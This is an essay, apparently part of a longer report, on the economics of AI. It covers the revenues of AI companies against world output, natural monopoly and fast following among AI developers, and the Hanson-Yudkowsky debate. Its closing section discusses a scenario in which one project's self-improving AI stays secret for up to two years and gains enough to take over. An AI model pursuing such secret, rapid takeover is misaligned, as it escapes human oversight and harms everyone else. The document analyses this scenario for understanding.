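Some of the delays that slowed the adoption of earlier technologies may not apply to later generations of AI. A company that already uses AI agents can often switch to a better model without changing much else. Advanced AI might also do part of the reorganising, by rewriting old software or training staff, and new firms could build their business around it from the start. Christiano expects deployment to speed up as AI becomes more capable. The supply of chips could still limit the speed of deployment, because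 a system able to do half of a country's office work would need enough computing power to do it.

Delays that affect only the weaker systems would make a fast takeoff more likely, because they would hold back the early growth that Christiano expects but not the later growth. He concedes a version of this for AI research, where he thinks an abrupt takeoff is very likely if people are unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up the work and then one day become willing. The same could happen in the wider economy. Suppose AI improved enough each year to add 10% to output, but regulation and caution kept firms from using it for seven years. The unused gain would have reached 95%. If the restrictions ended and firms caught up within a year, output would almost double in that year, even though the technology had never added more than 10% to potential output in any one year.

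## The size of AI projects beside the world economy

The companies that develop AI are still tiny compared with the world economy. Anthropic, which now has more revenue than its rival OpenAI, takes in about $1 for every $1,500 that the world produces. But its effect on output could be many times larger than its sales, because most of the benefit of a new technology goes to the people who use it.

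### Sizes in dollars

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) projected in October 2025 that world output would be $123.6 trillion in 2026, according to Voronoi's *The World’s 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*. The World Bank put 2025 output at $118 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The IMF's projection is more than a year old, but an error of a few percent would hardly affect a comparison with companies more than a thousand times smaller.

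AI companies usually quote a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A company that takes in $1 billion in March has a run rate of $12 billion, even if it earned much less in January. Anthropic's run rate reached $81 billion on 31 October 2026, according to the share-sale filing described in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). It booked $33.2 billion in revenue in the first nine months of the year, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

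OpenAI's annual recurring revenue is less certain. Mills (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported in *Scoop* in late September that it was nearing $70 billion, but OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, later said it had ended that month at close to $50 billion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* gives the same $50 billion for the end of November, citing unnamed sources. The lower figure is more believable because a named executive gave it and it fits better with third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, which The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* attributes to another unnamed source.

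The two companies also count revenue differently. According to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), a Russian news report, Anthropic includes the full value of sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI includes only its own share of some of them. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic's method records $100 and OpenAI's records $80.

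Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spend far more than either developer earns. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up their investment plans for 2026. The total was at least $640 billion in January and $720–745 billion in July. In October it was $720–740 billion, after Microsoft trimmed its plan because suppliers delivered capacity late. Most of the money goes on chips and data centres, though the total also includes ordinary investment such as Amazon's warehouses.

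According to UNESCO's statistics, the world spent a little under 2% of its output on research and development of all kinds in the early 2020s. The cost of a single frontier training run is less certain. Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI projected in 2024 that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, a figure best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

| | Amount | Date | Share of world output | Source |
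|---|---|---|---|---|
| World output | $123.6 trillion | 2026, projected in October 2025 | 100% | IMF, in Voronoi |
| All research and development | About $2.4 trillion | 2026, if the earlier share still holds | About 2% | UNESCO |
| Investment planned by the four companies | $720–740 billion | 2026, as of 30 October | 0.6% | Fitzgerald |
| Anthropic's run rate | $81 billion | 31 October 2026 | 0.07% | Khaleej Times |
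| OpenAI's run rate | $50 billion (unnamed sources) | End of November 2026 | 0.04% | Hindustan Times |
| One frontier training run | About $1 billion | 2027, projected in 2024 | 0.0008% | Cottier and colleagues |

The rows overlap, because the developers pay much of their revenue to cloud companies, including some of the four.

### What a 1% gain is worth

If AI raised world output by 1%, the gain would be worth about $1.24 trillion a year, or 1.7 times what the four companies plan to invest in 2026. A project that costs a thousandth of 1% of world output could in principle return a thousand times its cost in a year if it made everyone 1% more productive.

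Acemoglu forecast a 0.7% gain in TFP for the United States. A gain of that size across the world would be worth about $870 billion a year, still more than the four companies' investment, but it would take ten years to build up. If it grew evenly, it would add up to about $4.3 trillion over the decade, while investment at the 2026 rate would come to $7.3 trillion. On the most cautious forecast, the current boom would not pay for itself within ten years, even counting everyone's gains. With a gain of 3% over the same period, it would pay for itself more than twice over.

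Anthropic's prospectus cites a much larger estimate, from the research firm IDC, that AI's cumulative economic impact will reach $22.5 trillion through 2031. Anthropic considers this probably too low. If the count starts in 2026, IDC's estimate averages about $3.75 trillion a year, or 3% of world output. But estimates of "economic impact" often include spending on the technology itself, which is a cost to the buyer, and Anthropic was citing this one to prospective investors in its shares.

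### How much the developer keeps

Suppose an accountant uses AI to finish a ten-hour job in one hour. The nine hours saved are worth $450, and the AI company charges $5. If it charged $400, a rival with a similar model would offer the same service for less. The accountant's firm keeps most of the saving at first. Once other accountants have the same tool, they compete by cutting their fees, and clients get most of the benefit.

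In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated how much of the value of an innovation usually goes to the innovator. In his model, a firm that finds a cheaper way to make something keeps its price above the new cost and profits from the difference until rivals catch up. Rising productivity would therefore mainly raise profits if innovators kept most of the benefit, and mainly lower prices if they kept little. Using data on American nonfarm businesses from 1948 to 2001, Nordhaus concluded that innovators kept about 2.2% of the value their innovations had for society. He estimated that they began with about 7% of the benefit and judged that this share shrank by about a fifth each year.

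For an innovation that brings the same benefit every year, the calculation is roughly

share kept = initial share × r / (r + d)

where r is the rate at which people discount future income and d is the rate at which imitation erodes the innovator's share. With an initial share of 7%, an r of 9% and a d of 20%, the innovator keeps 2.2%. At that rate, a 1% gain in world output would bring all the innovators behind it about $27 billion a year in profit above the ordinary return on their capital.

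The 2.2% is an average over everything that raised productivity, from patented drugs to shop layouts that anyone could copy, so it is only a loose guide to AI. The formula is more useful for showing what would have to be different for an AI developer to keep a larger share. Holding on to an advantage matters at least as much as starting with a large one. A developer that started with 30% of the benefit would keep only about 3.5% in the end if it lost half of its share every year, but 19% if it lost 5% of its share a year.

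So far, advantages in AI have eroded quickly. The price of a given amount of AI work at the same level of performance has fallen 97% since the end of 2024, according to Morningstar figures in Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter came from models less than six months old. On that evidence, AI's d is far above 20% for any single model.

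A developer can renew its share by releasing a better model before customers leave the old one, as Anthropic has done repeatedly. Anthropic also charges by use, so its revenue rises when customers find more uses for its models. If a developer's AI could do a whole job and no rival had anything comparable, the developer could charge almost the worker's wage. It could also keep its best system for itself and compete with its former customers. Peter Singlehurst of the investment firm Baillie Gifford expects that "the vast amount of value will accrue to whoever is at the frontier", though his firm had invested about $1.5 billion in Anthropic.

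Neither developer yet keeps much of the gain as profit. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports from the company's filing that Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion and operating expenses of $17.5 billion that quarter. Its margin was 15% excluding share-based pay and some charitable charges. OpenAI reportedly lost $10.9 billion on its operations in the same quarter, more than its revenue. Some of these costs are for future models, so today's losses don't show how much the developers will eventually keep. For now, suppliers of chips and computing receive much of what customers pay.

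### Between ten and eleven doublings

Growth could still close a gap of this size surprisingly fast. Anthropic's run rate passed $70 billion around the end of September, when it stood at about $71 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. The number of doublings between $70 billion and the size of the world economy is

log₂(123,600 / 70) ≈ 10.8

October's $81 billion would have to double 10.6 times to match the world economy. That would take about 370 years at 2% growth a year, but AI companies have been growing far faster. Anthropic's booked revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Its run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and reportedly $65 billion at the end of July 2026 (Free Press Journal, *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of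 Expected IPO*).

The table shows how long revenue would take to equal today's world output if several recent growth rates continued. The Anthropic rows start from $81 billion and the OpenAI rows from $50 billion.

| Recent growth | Time to double | Years to reach $123.6 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's run rate, end of 2025 to October 2026 | 3.2 months | 2.8 |
| Anthropic's booked revenue, second to third quarter of 2026 | 5.4 months | 4.8 |
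| OpenAI's booked revenue, year to the third quarter of 2026 (unnamed source) | About 7.6 months | About 7 |
| Anthropic's run rate, July (reported) to October 2026 | 9.5 months | 8.3 |
| OpenAI's run rate, September to November 2026 (partly unnamed sources) | No growth | Never |

In the first row, a single company's revenue would equal world output in the summer of 2029. The time needed to reach that point ranges from less than three years to never, even though all the estimates are based on two companies over little more than a year. Anthropic's quarterly growth has also slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. If growth of this kind continued, a small starting size would not by itself stop a company from growing that large, but the calculation gives no reason to think it will continue.

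### Why the growth can't simply continue

Revenue overstates a company's share of the economy. World output counts only value added, which is what a business sells minus what it buys from other businesses. A baker who turns $1 of flour into a $4 loaf adds $3. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent nearly $9 billion on computing capacity and infrastructure. If almost all of that spending went to other companies, Anthropic's value added was at most about 45% of its revenue. Measuring value added instead of revenue widens the gap between Anthropic and the world economy by only about 1.2 doublings, or six months of growth at the latest quarter's pace.

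Demand is a more serious limit. At the end of 2025 Anthropic had just over 1,500 customers paying at least $100,000 a year, and by September 2026 it had 11,900. Two more increases by the same factor would bring the number to about 750,000. Well before then, revenue growth would have to come mainly from existing customers spending more, which they will do only if they have more work worth giving to AI.

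Falling prices make the target harder to reach. If workers everywhere received 53% of output, as in American business, the world's wage bill would be about $65 trillion a year. If AI did all of that work at a tenth of the wage, all developers together would earn $6.5 trillion, only about six doublings above Anthropic's current revenue run rate. To earn more at that price, they would need buyers to want far more work done than they do today. That may happen, but the huge growth in computer use did not raise computers' share of national income.

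New, cheaper models and contractual discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or 5% of its second-quarter revenue, but growing use more than made up for the loss. At OpenAI, revenue stalled in October and November, leaving its run rate nearly 20% below the company's internal forecast. The people who described the slowdown blamed it largely on the weak reception of one model, GPT-6.2. Anthropic's run rate rose by $10 billion in October alone, so OpenAI's stall is better evidence that spending can stop growing at one company than that customers have all the AI they want.

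Computing power is already short. Anthropic attributes its third-quarter operating loss mainly to capacity it rented at short notice. Nolan reports that this capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under the company's multi-year deals. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing fell. To secure supplies, the company has committed $900.9 billion to purchases and leases, mostly for computing. About $70.7 billion of that is due in the year to September 2027, and much of the rest extends as far as 2045. Anthropic also warns investors that its suppliers depend on outside finance, so the capacity it has ordered may arrive late, cost more or never arrive.

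The four large investors spent 84% more in the third quarter than a year earlier, a rate that doubles their spending about every 14 months. At its latest quarterly pace, Anthropic's revenue doubles every five and a half months. Cheaper chips and more efficient software can make up part of the difference. To make up the rest, Anthropic would have to take a growing share of the world's computing power or earn more from each chip.

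Investment also cannot keep growing by 84% a year for long. At that rate, it would reach a fifth of current world output in under six years, about the share of its own output that a rich country invests in everything, including houses, roads and factories. The companies' finances are already strained. Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion of cash left after investment in the third quarter of 2025, but a year later they were $45.2 billion short, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays figures from the Financial Times. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) notes that even these highly profitable companies can no longer fund such investment from their own earnings. Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares, and Meta is looking to raise $95 billion.

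The last limit on an AI company's growth is its customers' incomes. The IMF expects the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026 and 3.2% in 2027, according to Our World in Data's *How fast is the global economy growing*. Growth of 3.1% adds about $3.8 trillion of output a year. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, it would reach $1 trillion in about 20 months and rise by another $3.7 trillion over the following year, almost as much as the normal growth of the world economy. After that, the company could keep up this pace only by taking over spending that now goes to workers and other businesses, or by making the world economy grow much faster than 3%. There would be no spending left to take over after a few more doublings, so a company could approach the present size of the world economy only if the world economy became much larger.

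## What makes AI development concentrate or spread

Only a handful of companies can afford to train a frontier AI model, but none of them has stayed ahead for long. The high cost favours concentration, while the ease with which others learn to build similar models works against it. Whether one company could keep the gains from AI to itself will depend largely on which effect is stronger.

### Train once, sell many times

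*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) divides the costs of an AI model into three stages. The developer first trains a general-purpose model on a huge amount of data, which is by far the largest fixed cost. It then adapts the model to particular uses, which costs much less. Finally, it pays to run the model for customers, whom it usually charges by the token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes.

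Suppose that training costs $2 billion, running the model costs $1 per million tokens, and customers want 2,000 trillion tokens. A single firm spends $2 billion on training and another $2 billion on running the model, so its average cost is $2 per million tokens. If two firms share the market equally, each spends $2 billion on training and $1 billion on running its model, and the average cost rises to $3 because the industry pays for training twice to produce the same output.

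An industry is a natural monopoly when one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more firms can. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, the condition is

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

The example meets this condition at any level of demand if the firms' models are identical and one firm can get enough chips to serve everyone. How much the duplication matters depends on the size of the market.

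| Training cost | Tokens demanded | Average cost per million, one firm | Average cost per million, two equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 2,000 trillion | $2.00 | $3.00 |
| $2 billion | 20,000 trillion | $1.10 | $1.20 |
| $20 billion | 2,000 trillion | $11.00 | $21.00 |
| $20 billion | 20,000 trillion | $2.00 | $3.00 |

A tenfold rise in demand makes a second firm almost harmless, but a tenfold rise in training costs cancels that out.

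Two firms with identical models may also be unable to recover their training costs. If both charge $3, either can take the whole market by charging $2.90. The other will then charge even less, because it has already spent its training money and any price above $1 is better than no sale. The price falls to $1, and each firm loses its entire $2 billion. A company that foresees this will not enter the market. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) compares this to two ping-pong ball factories that could each supply the whole world but would never earn back the cost of their buildings.

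Companies avoid this outcome if customers see a difference between their models, because each can then charge more than its running cost. As a rough limit,

number of firms ≤ (price − running cost) × total quantity / fixed cost per firm

At a price of $4 per million tokens, the market in the example could support three firms. In practice, the fixed cost is much larger than the cost of one training run, because developers also pay for the experiments that lead up to it.

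### The case for concentration

Korinek and Vipra argue that economies of scope are as important as these economies of scale. One model can edit a report, plan a holiday and check code for errors, so its developer can spread the cost of training over many industries. A company that trained a model of the same quality for only one of those uses would have to recover the full cost from that use alone.

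Newcomers also need chips, data and skilled staff, all of which are scarce. Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that the computing power used to train leading models had grown about fourfold a year for 15 years, and spending on it about threefold. Developers already use much of the public text on the internet, and many publishers now block the programs that collect it, while Google and Meta can train on material from their own platforms. Developers can replace some of this data with AI-generated text, but that takes more computing power, so it does little to help a newcomer short of chips.

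Skilled researchers prefer to work where there are plenty of chips and other good researchers, so a new company has to pay extra to hire them away from leading companies.

Korinek and Vipra worry most that the AI market could tip, as many online platform markets did. In those markets, several companies lost money for years until most gave up and the survivors began to earn monopoly profits. AI shares some of the features that caused this, such as large economies of scale and users who tend to stay with a product they know. But network effects are much weaker in AI, because a person who uses ChatGPT gains little when someone else joins. Developers can learn from their users' conversations, though Korinek and Vipra say this is not the main source of better models. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who found that learning from data can even favour the company that is behind if extra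 data soon becomes less useful.

Vertical integration, in which one company controls several stages of production, could also concentrate the market. Google designs its own AI chips, and both Google and Microsoft have built AI into office software that their customers already use. When Korinek and Vipra wrote, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider while also developing models that would compete with OpenAI's, so it could have used its control of the computing supply against its partner. Integration can also benefit customers, because separate companies would each add a profit margin. Microsoft has since loosened at least one of these ties by selling Anthropic's models as well as OpenAI's through its cloud service.

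### Fierce competition in 2024

Korinek and Vipra's own evidence shows how quickly a lead can disappear. When they circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a public ranking in which people compare two chatbots' answers to the same request. The top four developers' scores were so close that the top model would beat the fourth only 58% of the time. Elon Musk founded one of the four, xAI, in March 2023, and it reached third place within 17 months.

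Prices fell just as fast. In less than 20 months, OpenAI cut the price of a given amount of output by 92% while improving the model. Observers thought the leading developers were charging barely enough to cover their running costs, roughly as one would expect from the example of two identical firms.

Spending on generative AI, however, was concentrated. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's own products received 39% of it, and Microsoft's, which used OpenAI's models, received another 30%. Google had 7%, and Anthropic was one of many companies grouped under "others". In late 2024 OpenAI still had far more users and revenue than its rivals, even though several of them had models about as good, so a company's commercial lead can evidently outlast its technical lead.

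OpenAI's models once had 69% of the market, counting Microsoft's products, but that share did not secure their lead, and Anthropic has since overtaken OpenAI in revenue. The change took about three years, which is slow compared with how often models are replaced but fast for an industry with such high fixed costs.

Some start-ups also left the market in the same period. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI in connection with a $650 million licensing deal. Amazon made a similar arrangement with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think these start-ups had realised that a market of a given size could support fewer developers as training costs rose.

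### How long a lead lasts

GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days, until February 2024. From then to June 2026, 17 models held the lead, none of them for as long as 100 days. Epoch AI calculates that their median time in the lead was about seven weeks.

This count exaggerates how often one company overtakes another, because it includes cases where a company's new model replaces its own older one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days from September 2024 and o1 led for the next 98, so the company stayed ahead for more than six months. OpenAI's o3-pro and GPT-5 together led for 119 consecutive days in 2025. The count also treats any increase in the score, however small, as a change of leader. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3, a difference far too small to show which was better. On this evidence, one company's lead sometimes lasts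 about half a year, but its closest rivals are seldom far behind.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, provide another measure of how fast capability spreads. Epoch AI found that the best of them trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026, up from three months between 2023 and October 2025. The four-month figure counts an open model as having caught up once the closed model is no longer clearly better. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months. The average gap on the index was 8 points, which also equals about six months of progress, since the frontier rises by about 15 points a year.

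The estimate that open models trail closed ones by six months may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. Developers of closed models also don't always release their best systems, and Epoch AI can compare only models that have enough published results.

### Why catching up is cheaper than leading

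A company can match last year's best model for less than that model cost to develop. Goldstein and Salib call this fast following, and it is central to their case against natural monopoly. They attribute it partly to the way a model's errors fall according to a power law as the computing power used to train it increases. If errors were proportional to (computing power)^−0.05, for example, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would train a model that made only about 12% more errors.

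The other reason is that software improves. Ho and colleagues estimated that its efficiency triples each year. At that rate, a follower that waits six months needs only 58% of the leader's computing power to build an equally good model, and one that waits a year needs a third.

In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 scored 150.0 on the index when OpenAI released it in August 2025. Eight and a half months later, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released V4-Pro, an open-weight model that scored 149.7. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about a seventh as much computing power for training. General progress in efficiency would have cut the computing power needed by a factor of about 2.2 over that period, leaving a factor of about three unexplained. DeepSeek may have found better methods or learned from its rivals' work, or its model may do better on public tests than in use. The estimate of the computing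 power used to train GPT-5 is also speculative, so the factor of three could be partly an error.

Knowledge spreads from leading laboratories to followers through published research and through people who leave. Google's researchers developed and published the transformer, the design on which today's language models are based. Most laboratories described their new methods fairly freely until late 2022, when the release of ChatGPT intensified competition and made them more secretive. People also take knowledge with them when they leave. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Musk co-founded OpenAI before starting xAI. Such departures partly offset the leaders' advantage in hiring, because the people they attract can later set up rivals.

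A follower can also train its own model to imitate a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. A developer that sells access to its model has to give customers those answers, so the sales that fund its research also help others copy the model.

Open weights remove most of the remaining work, because anyone can adapt an open model without paying for the original training. Companies that are behind have the most reason to release one. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta earned its money from advertising and had fallen behind in language models, so giving its Llama models away cost it little and won it a following. Those motives can change. Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, is closed. The strongest open models in Epoch AI's 2026 data come from Chinese developers such as Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek. If a few of these companies kept their best models closed too, the four-month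 lag could lengthen quickly.

Fast following allows an industry with very few leaders to spread its technology quickly. Reaching the frontier first requires an enormous research budget, but reaching the same point several months later does not. If followers took all of the leaders' customers, however, nobody could afford to develop the next frontier model, and followers would have less to copy. Fast following therefore lasts only while enough customers will pay extra for the newest systems.

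### What customers pay for

So far, many customers pay extra for closed models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied purchases through the model marketplace OpenRouter and checked many of the results against data from Microsoft's cloud service. It found that open models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores but consistently accounted for less than 30% of tokens used. If that price difference held across the whole market, open models would receive about 4% of spending.

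The price of any given level of ability has nevertheless fallen sharply. The price of matching the best performance available in 2023 has dropped about a thousandfold. Customers still pay roughly the same average price per token, because they have moved to better models as old ones became cheap.

Low prices also reflect how many companies now sell the same open models. Companies have been able to enter the market easily, except at the frontier. The number of companies running models for OpenRouter's customers grew from 27 to 90 during 2025, and some models were available from more than 20 of them. The number of organisations creating models rose from 43 to 85, and nearly all of that growth came from open models.

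Customers consider more than price and test scores when they choose a model. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, an earlier study that Demirer and colleagues' work replaces, reports that in spring 2025 OpenRouter's customers used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Claude cost more than twice as much and scored 60% to Gemini's 73% on a coding test. They may have noticed strengths that the test missed, or they may have built their software around Claude. Most customers who moved to Claude 3.7 Sonnet seem to have come from the previous version of Claude rather than from a competitor. When customers have reasons like these to prefer different models, several developers can charge more than their running costs, even though only one can have the best model.

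Most customers also rely on one model at a time. In Demirer and colleagues' data, more than half of firms use a single model in any given month, and most of the others use one model for over 90% of their usage. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports that only 36% of applications on OpenRouter used at least two models in April 2026. Fradkin found that usage was split across models much more in four popular applications, probably because each serves many people who choose their own models.

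A customer that uses only one model may still be able to switch to another. The ten leading models on OpenRouter in late 2025 had 20% of the market four months earlier, and none existed ten months earlier. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point that year. But OpenRouter's data don't cover people who use ChatGPT directly, and a large company with a long contract and staff trained on one system would probably switch more slowly.

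Researchers disagree about how strongly usage responds to price. *State of AI* (2026) compares different models and finds that models priced 10% lower get only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. That comparison understates the effect of price because more expensive models also tend to be better. Demirer and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing companies that sell the same model at prices that change from day to day. They find that a 10% price cut raises a seller's usage by slightly more than 10%.

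Even their figure probably misses slower reactions. In a standard pricing model, a firm that maximises its profit sets

(price − running cost) / price = 1 / elasticity of demand

where the elasticity is the percentage rise in sales after a 1% price cut. An elasticity of 1.1 would let a seller charge eleven times its running cost. That is hard to believe of a company selling the same free model as 20 others. More customers presumably switch over weeks or months than in a day, which would force sellers to charge much less.

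### Where the profits go

Profits tend to go to the companies whose customers have the fewest alternatives, and so far those have been chip suppliers rather than model developers. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips in early 2024. Several other steps in chipmaking were also near-monopolies. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, pay much of their revenue to suppliers of computing power and are still losing money. Companies that only run open models have the weakest position, because any competitor can offer the same product.

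*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that developers are in a "commodity trap", in which open models push prices down towards running costs while spending on staff, infrastructure and computing remains very high. Some developers also buy computing power from their own investors, which weakens the usual pressure on suppliers to lower prices. Amazon, for example, has invested $8 billion in Anthropic and is its main partner for training models.

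Developers' losses and computing bills fit this argument, but closed models sell for about ten times as much as open ones, which could not happen if buyers saw them as the same commodity. Developers seem able to charge well above their running costs for a new model, but they then spend the difference on the next one, which makes it hard to profit even with a distinctive product.

Chip suppliers' position could also weaken. Goldstein and Salib point out that Google's chips now compete with Nvidia's, so vertical integration has added a competitor to the chip market.

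### What could tip the balance

Rising training costs would reduce the number of leading developers only if they grew faster than customers' spending. Spending on computing for frontier models has grown about threefold a year, and so has the leading developers' revenue, so the number of firms that the market can support may not have changed much. If revenue and margins stopped growing while costs continued to triple each year, a market that could support five developers could no longer support even one after two years. The remaining developers would then have good reason to merge, share costs or slow down. Korinek and Vipra considered it unclear whether costs or revenue would grow faster, and it remains unclear.

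Developers could also withhold their best models. Competitors would then be unable to imitate the models' answers, and outsiders would find it harder to tell how far ahead the leader was. Selective access could give favoured customers part of the advantage, as when OpenAI let Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley use GPT-4 before their competitors could. But a developer that withholds a model gives up sales that would help pay for the next one. Withholding makes commercial sense only if the model is worth more inside the company than on the market, for example because it speeds up research.

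User data could matter more than it does now. Goldstein and Salib argue that it has become less important since late 2024, because models improve mainly by practising on tasks that a computer can check. For work that a computer can't check, such as managing a building project, a record of experts correcting an AI over several weeks might still be valuable and hard to copy.

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) models how learning from use could affect competition. A business adapts the leading developer's AI to its own needs and may later move to a new competitor. If the business learns little that is specific to the leader's AI, the leader charges a high fee and accepts that the business will leave. If such learning matters more, the leader keeps the business by restricting its system's openness. If it matters more still, the leader does best by cutting its fee and making the system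 more open, because extra use now makes the business more likely to stay. The model covers one such relationship and doesn't predict how concentrated the whole market would become.

Control of chips is a more direct threat to competition, because a developer without computing power cannot train models or serve customers. A company that only sells chips has little reason to favour one developer, since it earns more when several compete to buy from it. A chip company that also develops AI might prefer to keep scarce chips for itself, and Google could already do this.

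Research automation could change the balance most. If competitors had only weaker AI, the research feedback loop would help the leading developer pull further ahead. Korinek and Vipra warn that this could lead to a large monopoly if the returns to research are high enough. Economic theory offers little help in judging how likely that is. For example, *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) assumes a monopoly and leaves out AI that improves itself.

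A lead can become much more valuable even if followers take no longer to catch up. At the current pace of Epoch AI's index, a four-month lag equals 5 points. If automation made research ten times as fast for everyone, and followers still reached each level four months after the leader, the gap would be 50 points, more than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. Followers might catch up faster by automating their own research, but they would still need time to obtain chips and train new models. The short leads of the past few years are good evidence that today's methods spread quickly, but much weaker evidence about competition between companies whose AI does most of the research.

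## Whether one small project could outpace everyone else

Followers have so far caught up with the leading AI developer within months. A small project could outgrow the rest of the world only if it improved enormously in that time, or kept others from copying it for much longer than that. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued since 2008 about how likely this is. Hanson expects machines that can do most work to speed up growth, but he thinks the gains would spread across many companies and countries that trade with one another. Yudkowsky thinks one project's gains could stay local and come too fast for anyone else to respond.

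### The 2008 debate

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the blog posts in which the two first argued the question. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that owns a set of tools and uses each improved tool to improve the others. It sells very little and continues in private until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

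The closest real attempt Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart's. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 he showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience of a thousand computer professionals. He had a skilled team, many years to work and an unusually clear idea of what computers would become. But his tools don't seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubts that seeing modern software would have helped the team much. He thinks a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use it.

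Yudkowsky thinks Engelbart failed because his tools didn't change the minds designing them. A better text editor saves a programmer time but leaves the programmer's brain as it was. He compares this with evolution, which produced ever more complicated animals while natural selection itself hardly changed. The few changes that did affect the process, such as sexual reproduction, sped up all later evolution. An AI that could redesign itself would improve the intelligence doing the redesigning, which no human team has been able to do.

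Yudkowsky calls the result "FOOM", a local rise in one AI's ability to a level far above anything else. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him as expecting the rise to take weeks or hours rather than years or decades, but he told Hanson that his case would still hold if the rise took two years. Hanson replied that if people noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

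Hanson and Yudkowsky also discussed how large a gain in ability the AI would need to take over. Hanson, who measures ability by something like economic output, reasoned that with roughly ten billion people in the world, the AI would have to be about ten billion times as capable as one person, which is 33 doublings. Yudkowsky thought that removing the obvious flaws in human thinking, such as the time scientists spend on false leads, would make the mental part of research at least a thousand times faster, or about ten doublings. Hanson objected that people can spot a flaw in something without knowing how to build it, just as he can tell that a car's bumper is too heavy without knowing how to make a car.

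A modern AI company could start with far more than a single mind. Chan and colleagues estimate that one frontier developer's chips could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, which would cover about 20 of the 33 doublings. But its closest competitors also have large numbers of chips, so running many copies of its AI would not by itself put it far ahead.

### What each side needs to be true

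During the debate Hanson listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor finishes ahead of the others. The winner's lead tends to be larger if earlier wins make later ones easier, if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if the first to reach a valuable resource can easily defend it. It tends to be smaller if competitors buy from one another, share technical standards or learn one another's secrets. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added how quickly a competitor can turn its output back into an input. They agree on many of the relevant conditions but disagree about how they apply to AI.

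| | Hanson | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Source of progress | Thousands of small advances, most of them made elsewhere | A few deep insights that one team or its AI can find |
| Self-improvement | Later gains become harder to find and slow the loop | Each gain leads to further gains until the AI is far beyond human ability |
| Secrecy | Others copy or buy the methods before the lead becomes decisive | The project keeps its methods private for up to two years |
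| Outside inputs | Suppliers and customers share in the gains | The project needs little from anyone else |

Yudkowsky's outcome requires all four of his conditions at once, but they are not independent. An AI that could find most insights by itself would need fewer human researchers, so fewer people could leak its methods.

Hanson believes that the gains from major innovations have become more widely shared over time. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, but the groups that first took up farming and industry gained a much smaller advantage over the rest. He thinks this is mainly because information has become easier to copy. In *How lumpy AI services?* (2019), he recalls that Marx and Engels expected a monopolist to take over each industry and the monopolists to merge into a few firms that ran everything. That has not happened under capitalism, though the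 evidence comes from companies that all employed the same kind of worker.

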